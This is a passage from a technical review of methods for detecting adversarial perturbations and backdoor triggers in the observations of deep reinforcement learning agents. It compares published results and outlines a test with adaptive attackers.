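Two smaller projects are related but add no detection results. Pinder's *Adversary Detection Using Bayesian Approximations* includes a DQN trained to play Flappy Bird and tests how attacks affect its policy. Its documentation describes the work as unfinished and gives no figures. *Defense on unrestricted adversarial examples* (Sim, 2023), a final-year student project at Nanyang Technological University, put Bayesian neural networks into PPO agents to defend them against attacks such as FGSM. The project is more about withstanding attacks than detecting them, and its abstract reports no detection rate.

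The closest recent work is *PolicyGuard* (2026), which uses Bayesian uncertainty to detect backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants during training and later activates with a trigger in the observation. *PolicyGuard* scores each step by the posterior variance of a Gaussian process, which is high when the encoded state and action are far from a set of reference points. The encoder takes whole episodes as input, which are not available during play, so the method constructs several pseudo-trajectories and averages the middle half of their variances.

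Its theorem compares the expected scores of triggered and clean steps, so the scores of individual steps can still overlap. Detecting a backdoor trigger also differs from detecting an adversarial perturbation, because the attacker fixes the trigger in advance, whereas PGD can compute a new perturbation for each frame and take the detector into account. The method does not use a Bayesian convolutional network.

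Other recent Atari experiments use detectors mainly to show that a new attack is hard to notice. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the true positive rates of two non-Bayesian detectors on attacked frames in Pong, Seaquest and Qbert. These rates mean little without the matching false positive rates.

### Evidence from unfamiliar states

Researchers have more often tested whether an agent's uncertainty rises in situations absent from its training. These tests involve no attacker, but if a detector cannot recognise a new environment, there is little reason to expect it to recognise a perturbation.

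Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a 12 by 4 grid divided by a wall with gaps. During training, the agent started in the left half and had to reach a goal in the right half. In the test, the agent started on the right and the goal was on the left. They compared two dropout networks, one with a fixed rate of 0.05 and one that learned its rates, with two ten-headed bootstrapped networks, one of which had randomised priors. They used the epistemic uncertainty of the chosen action's value as the out-of-distribution score.

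Over 10,000 training episodes, both bootstrapped networks were always more uncertain in the mirrored grid than in the original, and randomised priors widened the gap. Both dropout networks were also more uncertain in the mirrored grid at some points, especially early in training, but later became more uncertain in the original. Learning the dropout rates did not prevent this, although Sedlmeier and colleagues had expected it to help. Their later UBOOD study found a similar weakness in dropout.

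The bootstrapped result is weaker than it sounds. The curves show the mean uncertainty of whole episodes, averaged over 30 evaluation runs, and such averages can separate cleanly even when the scores of single observations overlap. The mirrored episodes were also easy to detect, because the network received the positions of the agent, goal and walls on separate maps, and no training observation had a goal in the left half. A rule that checked for a goal there would have detected every mirrored episode. The networks were small and had no convolutional layers.

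Bykovets, Metz and colleagues (2022) came closer to the method in question in *How to Enable Uncertainty Estimation in Proximal Policy Optimization* by testing convolutional PPO agents on images from four Atari games. Their unfamiliar states were real frames from recorded play of advanced levels that the agents had never reached. They compared dropout with an ensemble and with Masksembles, which uses a small fixed set of partly overlapping dropout masks. Each method used four samples per frame.

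They computed two disagreement scores. Policy disagreement is the standard deviation of the policy network's outputs across the samples, averaged over the actions. Value disagreement is the standard deviation of the critic's estimate. The table gives the AUC for separating unfamiliar frames from familiar ones. The entropy column shows the best result any method achieved with predictive entropy.

| Game | Dropout, policy | Dropout, value | Masksembles, policy | Ensemble, policy | Entropy |
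|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Berzerk | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Space Invaders | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.45 |

Dropout detected adversarial observations clearly better than chance in Seaquest and Ms. Pac-Man, but only slightly better in Space Invaders. Which of its two scores worked better varied by game. Predictive entropy was useless in every game. Bykovets and colleagues had expected this because several actions can be equally good and because PPO's entropy bonus encourages the agent to spread probability across actions.

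With dropout, the agents' average scores were also lower than the ordinary agent's, by 4% in Berzerk, 10% in Ms. Pac-Man, 12% in Seaquest and 18% in Space Invaders. The loss of reward was much larger on four simulated control tasks without images. In three of these tasks, the value estimates made with dropout disagreed less on unfamiliar states than on familiar ones.

The ensemble's failure appears to contradict Sedlmeier and colleagues' results, probably because the training algorithms differed. PPO learns from data its current policy just produced, but Bykovets and colleagues trained all four networks on shared data. The ensemble agents barely learned to play, scoring 123 in Seaquest against the ordinary agent's 3,899, so their disagreement had little to do with skilled play. A DQN can learn from other policies' data, so sharing data is much less of a problem. This fits the finding in *Benchmark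 for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, 2021) that ensembles worked best on DQN agents.

Their benchmark changes the physics of two control tasks and corrupts the images in Pong. They tested dropout on the control tasks, but in Pong they used only ensembles and DropConnect, a variant of dropout that removes individual weights instead of whole units. They identified corruptions that made the agent fail, then measured detection on those. The table shows the best AUC over several trials for some of the Pong corruptions.

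| Corruption of the Pong image | DropConnect | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.38 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Motion blur, moderate | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| Motion blur, strongest | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Pixelation to 40% of the resolution | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Pixelation to 30% of the resolution | 0.57 | 0.63 |

Stronger noise was easier to detect, but stronger blur and pixelation were harder to detect, so the score did not simply measure how far a frame was from normal. The ensemble's AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.63 when pixelation removed more detail, possibly because an image with little detail produces weak features in every network, so the networks' outputs differ less.

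These figures overstate the detectors' typical performance because they are the best of several trials. In CartPole with altered gravity, DropConnect's best AUC was 0.99, but its five trials ranged from 0.69 to 0.99 and averaged 0.82. Even a detector with an AUC of 0.91 would catch only about a third of corrupted frames at a 1% false positive rate, if scores on both kinds of frame are normally distributed with equal spread. Charpentier and colleagues' CartPole tests were even less favourable to methods based on sampled networks. Some later work has moved away from using disagreement between networks. For example, *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) detects unfamiliar states by estimating how the environment moves from one state to the next.

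### Why a new environment is usually easier to detect

A new level or a blurred camera changes the observation without regard to the detector, but an attacker keeps the change small, and an adaptive attacker also keeps the detector's score low. DropConnect's AUC averaged only 0.68 on the weakest Gaussian noise in the Pong table, even though that noise has a standard deviation 60 times the limit on the size of the changes in Lin and colleagues' attacks.

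A new environment also tends to last, so averaging the score over many frames helps more than it does against a sparse attack.

Large changes can be harder to detect than small ones. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested a non-Bayesian detector for Atari PPO agents that measures how far a frame's internal features are from those of familiar frames. On an equal mix of normal and abnormal frames from Breakout, the basic version was right 88% of the time for FGSM at $\varepsilon=0.001$ and 95% at $\varepsilon=0.01$. When the abnormal frames came from two different games, its accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing. A version with a more outlier-resistant estimate of the normal features reached about 90% but still failed on some pairs of games.

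This is probably because an attack has to move the features to change the action, while an image from another game may leave them in an ordinary-looking position. Zhang, Sun and colleagues also aimed their FGSM attack at the policy's least likely action, which probably required a large movement. A perturbation that only swapped the two best actions could be much harder to detect.

Disagreement between sampled networks does not directly measure this movement, so results on unfamiliar environments cannot replace a test with attacks or even give a rough lower or upper limit on performance.

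### Parameter noise and attacks that transfer

Another group of experiments concerns whether random weights make an agent harder to attack. Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *Mitigation of Policy Manipulation Attacks on Deep Q-Networks with Parameter-Space Noise*, compared ordinary DQNs with NoisyNets on three Atari games. A NoisyNet draws the weights of its fully connected layers as

$$\theta=\mu+\Sigma\odot\epsilon,$$

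where $\epsilon$ is random noise, $\odot$ multiplies element by element, and training adjusts both $\mu$ and $\Sigma$. This is the same way of sampling weights as in Bayes by Backprop. The difference is that a NoisyNet has no prior and no complexity cost, so nothing in its training objective makes the noise match a posterior. Its purpose is to help the agent explore.

Behzadan and Munir attacked the trained agents with FGSM perturbations limited to one brightness level. In all three games, the NoisyNets lost less reward than the ordinary DQNs. The improvement was significant for black-box attacks, in which the attacker computed the perturbations on a replica of the agent. Behzadan and Munir suggest that random weights make perturbations transfer less well from the replica to the target. They also attacked agents during training, and the NoisyNets again deteriorated less. The attack hardly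 affected the NoisyNets in the game Assault.

Poor transfer would help a detector, because a perturbation that caused errors in only some of the sampled networks would raise the score. But the experiment measured transfer from a separately trained replica, and networks sampled around one set of means are far more alike than separately trained networks.

The experiment used only two models of each type per game, so differences between training runs could account for part of the result. The attack also took a single step, and its perturbations could have been weaker if the attacker computed the gradient from one random draw of the weights. Behzadan and Munir did not compute an uncertainty score, so their results provide evidence about resistance to attack but no detection rate.

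### A test that could settle the matter

The missing experiment is practical with existing methods. It would start with DQN and PPO agents on perhaps six Atari games, some with static backgrounds and some with changing scenery. Each agent needs at least five training runs per game, because the benchmark results above varied so much between trials. The researchers should report the average and the worst run instead of the best.

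The detectors should include dropout in the later layers, dropout in every layer, Bayes by Backprop, a Bayesian last layer and an ensemble of separately trained networks. Comparing these with frame prediction and feature distance would show whether a simpler method does better. For each network, the researchers should record mutual information, predictive entropy and, for a DQN, the variance of the gap between the two best actions. They should choose one score per detector before seeing any attacked frames. The ordinary network should always choose the actions, so that a poor detector does not also make the agent play worse.

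Attack strength should range from $\varepsilon=0.001$, where some undefended agents already fail, to at least 0.02, where robustly trained agents failed in Pong. FGSM alone would not be enough, since Feng and colleagues' classifier detectors did well against it but failed against PGD. The test should also include random noise of the same size and clean frames from later levels, as in Bykovets and colleagues' experiment. If the detector flags these as often as attacked frames, it is detecting novelty or noise, and an operator cannot use it to tell whether somebody is attacking.

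Attacks that do more than add faint noise are also worth including. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses an image-generating model to guide the changes. In the game Bank Heist, an undefended DQN scored 680 without an attack. When one version of the attack altered every frame, it scored 0, and five agents with various defences scored between 3 and 20. In Road Runner, the same five agents scored between 920 and 4,300 when the attack altered only a quarter of the frames, compared with a normal score of 13,500.

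The adaptive attacker is the most important part of the design. Let $a^*$ be the action the agent would choose on the clean frame $x$, $J$ the loss that measures how far the acting network is from choosing $a^*$, $u$ the uncertainty score and $\tau$ the threshold. The attacker solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\; J(\theta,x+\delta,a^*)-\lambda\max\big(0,\;u(x+\delta)-\tau\big).$$

The second term penalises a perturbation only if it would trigger the alarm. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two aims, and the researchers should try several values to avoid the imbalance that spoiled Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack. They should also average each gradient over many sampled networks. A separate condition could limit the attacker to the dozen or so steps that fit into one frame of a running game, but the main result should not depend on the attacker having slow hardware.

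Grosse (*On the Limitations of Bayesian Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*) noted in a 2022 talk that attacks can transfer between different methods, so there should also be a black-box version.

The tests should also include an attacker that tries to cause false alarms. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) reports that this works on a Bayesian image classifier trained on handwritten digits. Perturbations with a limit of 0.5 raised the classifier's predictive entropy on ordinary digits so much that entropy became nearly useless for recognising unfamiliar images. That limit is very large by Atari standards, and the test would show whether a much smaller one is enough to cause false alarms on an agent.

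The researchers would set each detector's threshold on clean episodes and then test it on new ones. The main figures should be the true positive rates at false positive rates of 1% and 0.1%. Measuring a false positive rate of 0.1% takes a lot of data. In 100,000 clean frames, or about 80 episodes of Pong, a detector with that rate would raise about 100 false alarms, and these could come from only a few unusual situations. The researchers should therefore calculate the margin of error by resampling whole episodes, not single frames.

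Detection rates do not reveal whether the missed frames were the ones that lose the game, so the test should measure reward as well. If $G$ is the average score in each condition, the share of the lost reward that the detector recovers is

$$\frac{G_{\text{attack, detector}}-G_{\text{attack}}}{G_{\text{clean}}-G_{\text{attack}}} .$$

If a Pong agent scores 21 without an attack, −21 under attack and 0 under attack with the detector, the detector has recovered half the loss. Running the detector without an attack would show how much false alarms lower the score. The results also depend on what the agent does after an alarm, so one condition should give the agent the true frame after every alarm. No real system could do this, but it would show the most that the detector could achieve with a perfect fallback.

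Finally, the researchers should find the smallest perturbation that removes half the agent's reward, with and without the detector. If an adaptive attacker needs almost the same $\varepsilon$ either way, the detector adds no useful protection, however well it catches static attacks. If the attacker needs clearly larger perturbations in most games, at a false alarm rate that an operator could accept, Bayesian disagreement would be worth using in an agent's defences. If evasion seems to require more than about twice the perturbation that the best robust agents can withstand, Tramèr's reduction gives a reason to suspect that the attack is too weak before concluding that the detector works.

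## Other ways to detect attacked observations

A Bayesian detector would have to outperform methods that need no posterior, several of which already have published results on agents. These methods measure other signals, such as the curvature of the policy's loss or the activations inside its network. Most of them can set an alarm threshold using only clean data, so a Bayesian detector has no advantage over them in that respect.

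### Curvature of the policy's loss

The most thoroughly tested alternative on Atari measures how the policy's loss curves around a frame. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions*, tested it in seven games. Let $a^*$ be the action that the agent prefers on the frame $x$ it receives, whether or not somebody has altered that frame. The loss $J(x)=-\ln \pi(a^*|x)$ is low when the agent strongly prefers that action. The detector computes the gradient $g$ of this loss with respect to the pixels, takes a small step $\eta$, and compares the loss at the new point with the value that the gradient predicts:

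$$\eta=h\,\frac{\mathrm{sign}(g)}{\|g\|_2},\qquad L(x)=J(x+\eta)-\big[J(x)+g\cdot\eta\big],$$

where the defender chooses the step size $h$. If the gradient predicts a rise of 0.50 and the loss rises by only 0.25, then $L$ is −0.25, which means that the loss curves downward along the step. If the loss rises by 0.52, $L$ is 0.02.

To set the threshold, the defender records $L$ during a clean run and calculates its mean $\bar L$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The defender flags a new frame if $|L(x)-\bar L|>t\sigma$, choosing $t$ to give the desired false positive rate. With a clean mean of −0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.05, a frame with $L=0.02$ is 5.4 standard deviations from the mean.

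The reason to expect a difference is that an attacked frame comes out of a search for a nearby image on which the wrong action has a low loss. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen model the attacker as minimising $J(x)+D(x)$, where $D$ penalises distance from the true frame. At a local minimum this sum cannot curve downward in any direction, so $J$ can curve downward no more sharply than $D$ curves upward:

$$\lambda_{\min}\big(\nabla^2 J(x')\big)\ge -c .$$

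Here $x'$ is the attacked frame, $\lambda_{\min}$ is the most negative curvature of the loss in any direction, and $c$ is the largest curvature of the penalty. This limit does not apply to clean frames, because training adjusts the network's weights, not the pixels. In the experiments, $L$ was generally negative on clean frames and clearly higher on attacked ones.

The theory explains these results only loosely. Carlini-Wagner attacks should be the easiest to detect, because they minimise almost exactly this kind of sum, but FGSM attacks were much easier to detect, even though FGSM takes a single step and does not search for a minimum. The negative second derivatives are also a problem. While no ReLU switches on or off, a ReLU network is linear, and this loss is a convex function of the network's outputs, so the second derivative cannot be negative. If the agents had the usual Atari architecture,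 the negative values must come from steps long enough to switch some of the units. The choice of $h$ probably matters more than the derivation suggests.

The table shows the percentage of attacked frames that three detectors flagged at a 1% false positive rate. Each range covers the seven games. The noise version replaces the gradient step with random noise and records only the change in the loss. The odds detector, which Roth and colleagues designed for image classifiers, measures how noise shifts the odds between outputs. DeepFool moves an image towards the nearest decision boundary, and the elastic-net attack is a Carlini-Wagner variant that changes fewer pixels.

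| Attack | Curvature | Noise version | Odds detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99–100 | 41–99 | 26–91 |
| Momentum iterative | 91–100 | 47–99 | 50–93 |
| DeepFool | 86–100 | 27–94 | 23–61 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 71–99 | 12–79 | 0–12 |
| Elastic net | 69–94 | 21–74 | 1–21 |
| Carlini-Wagner, adaptive | 38–85 | 10–62 | – |

Each frame requires one gradient and two evaluations of the policy. If a gradient takes about twice as much computation as an evaluation, the total is about four ordinary passes, one of which the agent needs anyway. Ten dropout samples take less computation than that if only the later layers are random and more if every layer is, so neither method is clearly more efficient.

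Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen tried two adaptive attacks. The first, feature matching, searched for a perturbed frame whose raw outputs resembled those of a clean frame with a different preferred action. It cut the odds detector's true positive rate to between 0.6% and 1.6% in six games, but the curvature detector still caught 86% to 99% of the frames. The second attack added $\lambda L$ to the Carlini-Wagner objective to lower the detector's statistic during the search, and ran for up to 30,000 iterations. Its results are in the last row of the table, with the lowest rate in Seaquest and the highest in Road Runner.

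A better attack might lower these rates further. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen found that less detectable perturbations changed the agent's action less often, and they kept only settings in which the attack lost at most 10% of its impact. Many attackers would accept a larger loss to avoid detection. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen's objective also pushes $L$ down without limit, but the detector flags values too far above or below the clean mean, so some perturbations may have been detected because they made $L$ too low. However, an attacker could not run 30,000 iterations between two frames of a live game.

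Even the reduced rates would be useful against an attack that lasts a whole game. In Pong, the detector caught 71% of the adaptive attacks. If an attacker altered 120 well-timed frames out of 1,250, as Kos and Song did, the detector would flag about 85 of them and raise about 11 false alarms on the rest. An operator could tell something was wrong, though perhaps only after the agent had lost several points. The curvature detector seems to work better against adaptive attacks than dropout did on image classifiers, but the models and attacks are too different for a firm comparison.

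### Activations inside the network

An agent computes its internal activations on every step, so a detector can use them with almost no extra computation. In *Detecting Attacks Against Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues used the activations of a PPO agent on a simulated highway. The agent reads the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles rather than an image, and its two hidden layers produce 512 activations. They fitted eleven standard outlier detectors to the activations from 500 clean steps, each from a different episode to avoid correlated samples.

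The attacks used 20 steps of PGD to make the agent brake, accelerate or keep changing lanes. At the largest attack size, eight of the eleven detectors had an AUC of 1.00 on all three attacks, and the worst had 0.90. None of the detectors had trained on attacked data.

However, these perturbations were very large. The inputs ran from 0 to 1, and the limit on the perturbation's length (the square root of the sum of squared changes) was 3.0. If the agent read 25 numbers, like the highway agent that Mohan and colleagues attacked, that limit would allow a change of 0.6 in each. A high AUC at that size is little evidence that the method would detect imperceptible perturbations.

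Pintor and colleagues also measured how often the car crashed when an alarm ended the drive, simulating a stop in the emergency lane. They set the threshold to flag 10% of clean steps, and the detector prevented crashes under all three attacks. But drives lasted up to 40 steps, so if false alarms were independent, about 98.5% of full-length clean drives would also have ended in an emergency stop. A car that stops early that often has few chances to crash. Correlation between steps would reduce the 98.5%, but the false positive rate is still far too high for a real car.

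They did not test an adaptive attacker, who could look for a perturbation that changes the action but keeps the activations close to normal. The closest equivalent for images is the feature-distance detector that Zhang, Sun and colleagues tested on Atari.

### Uncertainty from a separate model

The backdoor detector *PolicyGuard* also uses epistemic uncertainty as its score. The uncertainty comes from a separate model of the agent's trajectories, so the defender doesn't need access to the policy's weights.

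The score rises with the distance between the encoded step and the Gaussian process's reference points. With one reference point at distance $d$, and leaving out a term for uncertainty in the fitted values, it is

$$U=1-e^{-d^2/\gamma^2},$$

where $\gamma$ sets the scale of distance. The score is 0 at the reference point, 0.22 at half of $\gamma$ and 0.98 at twice $\gamma$. This is the radial basis function kernel, which behaves as the off-manifold hypothesis requires. But the distance is between outputs of a trained encoder, so a perturbation that gives a frame familiar features would still get a low score. The theorem behind the method assumes that triggered steps lie farther from the reference points than clean ones, which is most of what a defender would want it to prove.

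Fitting the model took 20,000 clean episodes of up to 200 steps each. For its best results, the method needs at least 64 artificial trajectories for every new step. It builds them by joining the agent's recent history to the later parts of recorded episodes. This took slightly longer than two simpler backdoor detectors and about 9% less time than SHINE, which needs the complete episode before it can give a result.

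*PolicyGuard* had an average AUC of 0.856 on three Atari games, where the trigger was a three-pixel-wide patch of random pixels in a corner of the screen. It averaged 0.859 on four two-player games with simulated robots, where the trigger was a sequence of moves by the opponent. A detector called STRIP averaged 0.900 on Atari, but it needs the policy's action probabilities. When the attacker put the bad behaviour in a separate policy that an if-statement switched on, STRIP's AUC fell to 0.482, while *PolicyGuard* scored 0.868.

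The Atari test used only the first four steps after each trigger. Agents usually needed at least seven bad steps in a row to fail, so an alarm within those four could come in time. The false positive rate is a bigger obstacle. Against a newer backdoor attack called Q-Inception, the method detected 75% of triggered steps in Pong and 80% in Breakout, but it also flagged about 10% of clean steps, or about 90 false alarms a minute at 15 decisions a second.

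Two experiments involved attackers who knew about the detector. In two of the robot games, the attacker adjusted the planted actions until their uncertainty matched that of normal play, then trained the agent to perform them. The backdoor failed when 40% or less of the training data was poisoned. Above 40%, it began to work, but the agent also played much worse without the trigger, and the uncertainty rose well above normal levels.

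In Breakout, the attacker optimised the pixel patch to minimise the Gaussian process's variance. The detector's AUC was still 0.837, compared with 0.869 for the ordinary trigger. But the defender updated the Gaussian process after the attacker chose the patch, and *PolicyGuard* suggests that the patch overfitted to the old version, so the result doesn't show how well the detector would do against a patch designed for the version in use. An attacker who alters frames individually would have a further advantage, because they could adapt each perturbation to the current score.

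### Reconstruction and detectors trained on attacks

A detector can also learn to reconstruct normal observations and raise an alarm when the reconstruction is poor. *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (Xiong, Eappen and colleagues, 2022) does this for five simulated robots whose observations contain between 11 and 376 numbers. A recurrent autoencoder, trained on clean sequences, compresses and rebuilds the latest observation. The detector raises an alarm if any number differs from its reconstruction by more than a threshold. A second autoencoder then estimates the true observation, and the agent acts on that estimate.

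Only the second network needs attacked examples, and Xiong and colleagues made these by perturbing recorded observations, so they didn't have to make a robot fall to collect them. On clean data, the detectors were right at least 95% of the time, and the defended agents kept 91% to 100% of their normal reward. In nearly all the tests, the detectors missed fewer than 4% of attacked observations.

The denoiser restored most of the lost reward in some tasks and little in others. Under attack, one agent for the HalfCheetah robot scored 1,770 without the denoiser and 8,946 with it, about the same as without an attack. One agent for the Ant robot scored only 1,042 with the denoiser under its worst attack, compared with 5,538 without an attack.

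An adaptive attacker then targeted the policy and denoiser together while trying to keep the reconstruction error low. In the worst case, the reward was 28% lower than under the ordinary attack. But in 23 of 40 combinations of agent and attack, the reward was higher, once by 63%. An attacker who knows more can always use the ordinary attack, so these increases suggest the adaptive search was poor. Xiong and colleagues attribute the increases to the randomness of the autoencoders and the difficulty of deceiving two networks at once. Averaging the gradient over many random draws, as Feng and colleagues did with Bayesian classifiers, might have produced a stronger attack.

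Other detectors train directly on attacked examples. Hickling, Aouf and Spencer (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection based on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built two for a simulated drone that steers around obstacles using depth images. Both use SHAP values, which estimate how much each input contributed to a decision. One applies a convolutional network to the SHAP values of every pixel. It was right 80% of the time on an equal mix of clean and attacked images, but computing the SHAP values took 13 to 21 seconds per step, long enough for the drone to have finished the course.

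The second detector calculates SHAP values for only 48 internal features and feeds the values from ten steps to a recurrent network. This took about 0.02 seconds and raised the accuracy to about 91%. If its error rate were the same on clean and attacked steps, it would still flag about 9% of clean steps. Hickling and colleagues trained and tested both detectors on the same type of iterative attack, so the accuracies may not carry over to other attacks. They also did not test an adaptive attacker.

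They report that attacks reduced the share of completed runs from 97% to 35%, but part of this drop came from switching off a system that pushed the drone away from obstacles. Without that system, the drone completed 80% of its runs even when it was not attacked.

### Attacks that do not search each frame

Tekgul and Marchal's attacker computes a universal perturbation from one recorded episode, using only the frames on which the choice of action matters most, judged by how much the Q-values differ after a softmax. An algorithm goes through these frames repeatedly. Whenever the perturbation fails to change the action on a frame, the algorithm finds the smallest addition that changes it. The algorithm stops once the perturbation changes the action on enough frames. Adding the final perturbation to a new frame takes 0.027 milliseconds. In three Atari games, a perturbation limited to 0.01 per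 pixel was enough to remove the agents' entire return.

Frame prediction, which compared favourably with dropout in Lin and colleagues' tests, could not restore an agent's performance against these perturbations, possibly because the past frames it uses to predict the current one contain the same pattern. Tekgul and Marchal proposed another detector, AD3 ("action distribution divergence detector"), and report that it detects all known perturbations against agents, including their own universal ones. Hickling and colleagues point out that AD3 gives its results over a whole episode, which makes high detection rates easier to reach than with single frames. An alarm may therefore come too late to keep the agent from losing the game.

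An attacker could spend days looking for one universal pattern that changes the agent's actions while keeping a Bayesian detector's sampled networks in agreement, then add it to every frame almost instantly. Finding such a pattern may be hard because it must work on many frames and many networks, but nobody appears to have tried.

The attack in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* is also fast, taking 1.6 milliseconds to produce a perturbation in Pong. It trains a transformer on recorded attacks to generate each perturbation from recent observations, actions and earlier perturbations. A second network estimates how much damage is possible in the current state, which steers the transformer towards perturbations that lower future reward. In Breakout, the attack cut a DQN agent's score from 356 to 6.6, whereas FGSM cut it to 34. The perturbation's length is limited to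 1.5, or about 0.009 per number in an Atari observation, which is close to the usual $\varepsilon=0.01$.

Two general detectors, EPS-AD and layer regression, did much worse against this attack than against FGSM. EPS-AD compares a frame's statistics with those of natural samples, and layer regression measures how differently an attack affects a network's layers. Across Pong, Seaquest and Qbert, they flagged 77% to 87% of FGSM frames but only 35% to 47% of frames from the new attack. The same detectors scored both attacks, so the drop is informative even without false positive rates. The new attack was not trained to evade them, since its training penalised only the size of the perturbation.

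The curvature detector may have a similar weakness. Its theory assumes that the attacker optimised each frame separately, which is not true of a universal pattern or of a perturbation that a trained network produces in one pass. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen tested it only against attacks that use the gradient at each frame.

### The results side by side

The figures in the table below cannot be used to rank the detectors, because the studies used different attacks, games and perturbation sizes. They also reported different metrics, and an AUC cannot be compared with an accuracy or with a detection rate at a fixed number of false alarms. No study has tested all these detectors and a Bayesian policy on the same attacked frames.

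| Detector | Agent's input | Data for fitting | Extra work per step | Main result | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature (Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen) | Atari images | A clean run | One gradient, two evaluations | 71–99% of Carlini-Wagner frames at 1% false positives | Caught 38–85% |
| Activations (Pintor and colleagues) | Vehicle positions and speeds | 500 clean steps | One outlier score | AUC 0.90–1.00 at the largest attack size | Not tested |
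| Trajectory uncertainty (*PolicyGuard*) | Atari images, robot states | 20,000 clean episodes | 64 or more artificial trajectories | Average AUC about 0.86 against backdoors | AUC 0.837 in Breakout, after an update |
| Reconstruction (Xiong and colleagues) | Robot states | Clean sequences; attacked copies for the denoiser | One autoencoder pass, two after an alarm | At least 95% accuracy on clean data | Reward up to 28% lower |
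| SHAP values over ten steps (Hickling and colleagues) | Depth images | 15,000 clean and 15,000 attacked samples | About 0.02 seconds | About 91% accuracy on an equal mix | Not tested |
| Frame prediction (Lin and colleagues) | Atari images | A million frames per game | One predicted frame, one extra evaluation | Compared favourably with dropout in five games | Not tested |
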